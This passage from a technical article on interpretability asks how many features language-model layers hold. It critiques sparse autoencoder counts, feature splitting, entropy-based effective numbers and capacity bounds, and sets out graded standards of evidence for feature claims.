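Larger dictionaries find concepts that smaller ones miss. The two larger dictionaries had earthquake latents near the San Francisco group, and the smallest had nothing similar. The team also checked for hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of active latents. Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active latents. This relationship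 gives no upper limit on the count as long as rarer concepts remain.

But some of the growth comes from splitting, as with the eleven latents for San Francisco. The penalty on activity can favor splitting even when the layer has gained no feature. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular feature directions of length one, for "San Francisco" and "bridge", and a text about the Golden Gate Bridge activates both with value 1. Two separate latents can rebuild the activations exactly with a total activity of 2. A third latent that points halfway between them can produce the same exact reconstruction alone, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty by 29%, which favors including the third latent if the dictionary has room. If every pair of 1,000 features got its own latent, the dictionary would gain 499,500 latents.

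Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. These representations don't divide into single directions. A sparse autoencoder can approximate a curve with a few latents or with hundreds, and neither is the correct number of features.

More recent work casts doubt on the scores researchers use to judge dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and co-authors (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, and that these came close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Such evaluations typically test how well a verbal description predicts a latent's activity, or how editing along its direction changes the model's output.

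At width 4,096, the closest of a million random directions has a cosine of only about 0.08 with any given feature direction. Unless training moves a direction a long way, it stays far from the features it supposedly represents. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own directions, and multiplying the number of latents by the share that score well does not give a feature count. An evaluation needs this baseline before anyone can credit its score to what training learned, though the result doesn't show that fully trained latents are meaningless.

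### Counts based on entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to make the count less dependent on dictionary size by giving rarely used latents less weight. Let $p_i$ be latent i's share of the total activity of all latents over a set of inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

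| Latents and their shares of total activity | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Four latents, 25% each | 4 |
| Four latents, with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% | 1.18 |
| Eight latents, 12.5% each | 8 |

Bereska and colleagues interpret this number as the fewest neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they say that a layer is in superposition when this number exceeds its number of neurons. The second row gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. If all four features can occur in any combination, separate linear readouts need four dimensions, no matter how rarely three of them are active. Similarly, two features in opposite directions along one dimension have an effective number of only 1.06 if one of them accounts for 99% of the activity.

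To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated a reference value from each model's weights, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents on its activations and calculated the effective number from those. The two values correlated at 0.94, which supports using the measure to rank networks by how much superposition they have. The correlation doesn't show that the absolute numbers are right, though, because a measure that always gave twice the right answer would have a correlation of 1.

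They also varied the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 latents for a network with 64 hidden neurons. The effective number leveled off with a moderate penalty on activity but kept growing with a weak one. They attribute the growth to splitting. If every latent splits into two equally active ones, as between the first and third rows of the table, the effective number doubles even though the network is unchanged.

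In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active in an early feedforward layer. The paper's text gives an effective number of 5,600 for this layer, while a figure caption gives 10,000, about 20 times the number of neurons. Either number would mean superposition by the paper's definition, but the discrepancy is a reason not to quote either one as a feature count.

The measure can't show which latents are real features, whether several belong together, or whether the network uses them. It also doesn't account for which features occur together. Two equally active features have an effective number of 2 whether they are always active on the same inputs or never are, though the interference is very different in the two cases. Bereska and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing networks under identical settings. In one comparison, dropout, a training method that randomly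 switches off neurons, reduced the effective number by up to half. This suggests that storing features redundantly leaves room for fewer of them.

### Six levels of claim

None of these counts includes a test of what each feature does. The six levels on which Shi and colleagues grade evidence require the following:

| Level | What researchers have to show | Example for "is in French" |
|---|---|---|
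| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better with the activations than a specified guess without them | A decoder detects French better than always guessing the most common language |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature within a stated error | One linear readout with a threshold works on new texts |
| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale | The direction is the one along which the model encodes French, and not merely a readout that works |
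| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | It continues French texts as before |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior by the claimed route | Removing it stops the model from answering in French |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes that researchers did not use to build it | It predicts what happens when someone alters "French" and "question" together |

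Meeting the standard for one level does not imply meeting the standards for the levels below it. For example, a decoder may recover a feature's value while the feature's direction remains unknown, and a reconstruction may preserve a model's behavior even though the original computation worked differently.

### What four common claims require

The claim that many features could fit is about feature capacity. It needs no evidence from a trained model, but it must specify a width, a permitted error, a type of decoder and a number of active features. The packing and interference estimates given earlier support the claim for a million random directions at width 4,096, with 20 features active at random. Guha's counts give only a width and an overlap. They aren't evidence for any of the six levels, because they don't refer to particular features.

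**The next layer can read the features.** This claim is also about feature capacity, but for the directions a trained model actually has, and evidence for it belongs at level 2. Shi and colleagues propose a suitable measure, the packing degree, which is the number of features a single decoder recovers within a stated error, divided by the layer's width. A packing degree above 1 would show directly that a layer holds more usable features than dimensions.

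The choice of decoder matters even here. With purely linear readouts, the average R² across m uncorrelated features in d dimensions can't exceed d/m, so at most 4,551 features can each reach an R² of 0.9 at width 4,096, a packing degree of 1.11. Readouts with a threshold or ReLU can exceed this limit, and they are closer to what a neuron in the next layer does.

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder is by definition a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so the autoencoder can always recover its own latents. The outputs of 34 million random readouts could be recovered just as perfectly, so this recovery is not a sufficient test. Researchers need to test whether readouts recover properties defined in some other way, using the controls that probes require.

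The number of active latents also raises a problem. The estimate that allowed about 35 active features at width 4,096 implies that 300 equally strong features would need a width of about 35,000. Claude 3 Sonnet's width is unknown, but 300 independent features would be hard to fit in a typical layer. Many of the active latents may be weak, which would reduce the interference, or several may be fragments of one feature. The next layer may also never read most of them separately.

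**The model computes and uses the features.** For arbitrary lists of ANDs, the relevant capacity is computational, roughly 1.4 million outputs at width 4,096. A model may do better if its features follow a regular pattern. Evidence of use begins at level 5.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one latent was active on code that adds numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The team fixed this latent at five times its usual maximum while Claude read code that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. The team also built probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find some of the latents. Steering with those directions usually failed, even where steering with the latents had worked.

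These experiments are persuasive for the latents tested, though fixing a latent so far above its normal range may have side effects. But the team tested only a tiny share of the dictionary, and chose those latents because they were interesting. To estimate how many latents the model uses, researchers would have to test a random sample and compare it with random directions. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen latents passed, the plausible share would be about 72% to 88%, or 8.6 to 10.6 million of the 12 million active latents. This would still be a count of latents, not features, since all eleven latents for San Francisco might pass without being eleven features.

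To show that a list of features is complete, we would need to know how many features the layer has, and none of the capacities provides that number. None of the six levels covers completeness either, since each concerns features that someone has already proposed. Level 3 comes closest if a method provably recovers every direction. According to Shi and colleagues, results of this kind need strong assumptions or extra access to the system. For example, the method in Liu (2026) recovers more directions than there are dimensions in one class of functions, but it requires choosing the inputs and observing the function's noisy outputs. A sparse autoencoder normally receives only recorded activations.

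A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without matching the model's features. Suppose a layer has 20 common features that are active on every token and contribute equally to the variance, plus a million rare features that are each active on one token in a billion. The rare features add an average of only 0.001 active features per token. If all features have similar strength, a dictionary that misses all the rare ones can still explain about 99.995% of the variance. If the layer has 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 perpendicular directions with positive and negative coefficients can reconstruct every activation vector exactly, whatever the model's features are.

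The evidence would be better if the count stopped growing as dictionaries got larger, the dictionaries covered lists like the London boroughs well, and the method found every feature that researchers had planted in test networks. Even then, the method could miss very rare features.

### Does an upper bound say anything about a trained model?

The best argument that a model's capacity indicates how many features it actually stores is that features compete for space. The networks of Elhage and colleagues usually stored the features they could store at an acceptable error, and language models trained on enough fictional biographies stored close to 2 bits per parameter. If text contains far more useful features than any layer can hold, training should push a model toward its limit, and a good estimate of that limit would also be a rough estimate of the number of features stored. A bound on capacity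 can also rule out claims, such as that a layer of width 4,096 makes 10,000 features linearly readable in every combination.

The opposing argument is that the usual geometric limit is too high for a model ever to reach. At width 4,096 and an overlap of 0.2, the packing formula guarantees 6 × 10¹⁷ directions, or 60,000 for every token in a training set of ten trillion. The model would run out of data to learn more features from long before it ran out of directions. The limit is also the same for an untrained network of the same width.

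A network can also have far fewer features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues measured about 12 effective features in small transformers that reverse sequences, although the original version had 45 dimensions. They found that narrowing the network to fewer than about 12 dimensions reduced performance without producing superposition, and suggest that the task's features aren't sparse enough to share dimensions. Overlap between features also doesn't prove that a layer has too few neurons to keep them separate. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-authors in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron, although there were enough neurons for each to have its own.

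The second argument seems stronger for limits based only on pairwise overlap. Limits that also consider the number of active features or the information in the weights are more useful because models may come close to them. Specifying an arbitrary pair from a million features takes about 39 bits. A model with eight billion parameters, storing 2 bits in each, could therefore specify at most about 410 million arbitrary ANDs in a given order across all its layers. This is less than a billionth of the number of directions that fit in a single layer at an overlap of 0.2. The model could exceed the 410 million limit only if its features follow regular patterns, so that one rule in the weights specifies many of them.
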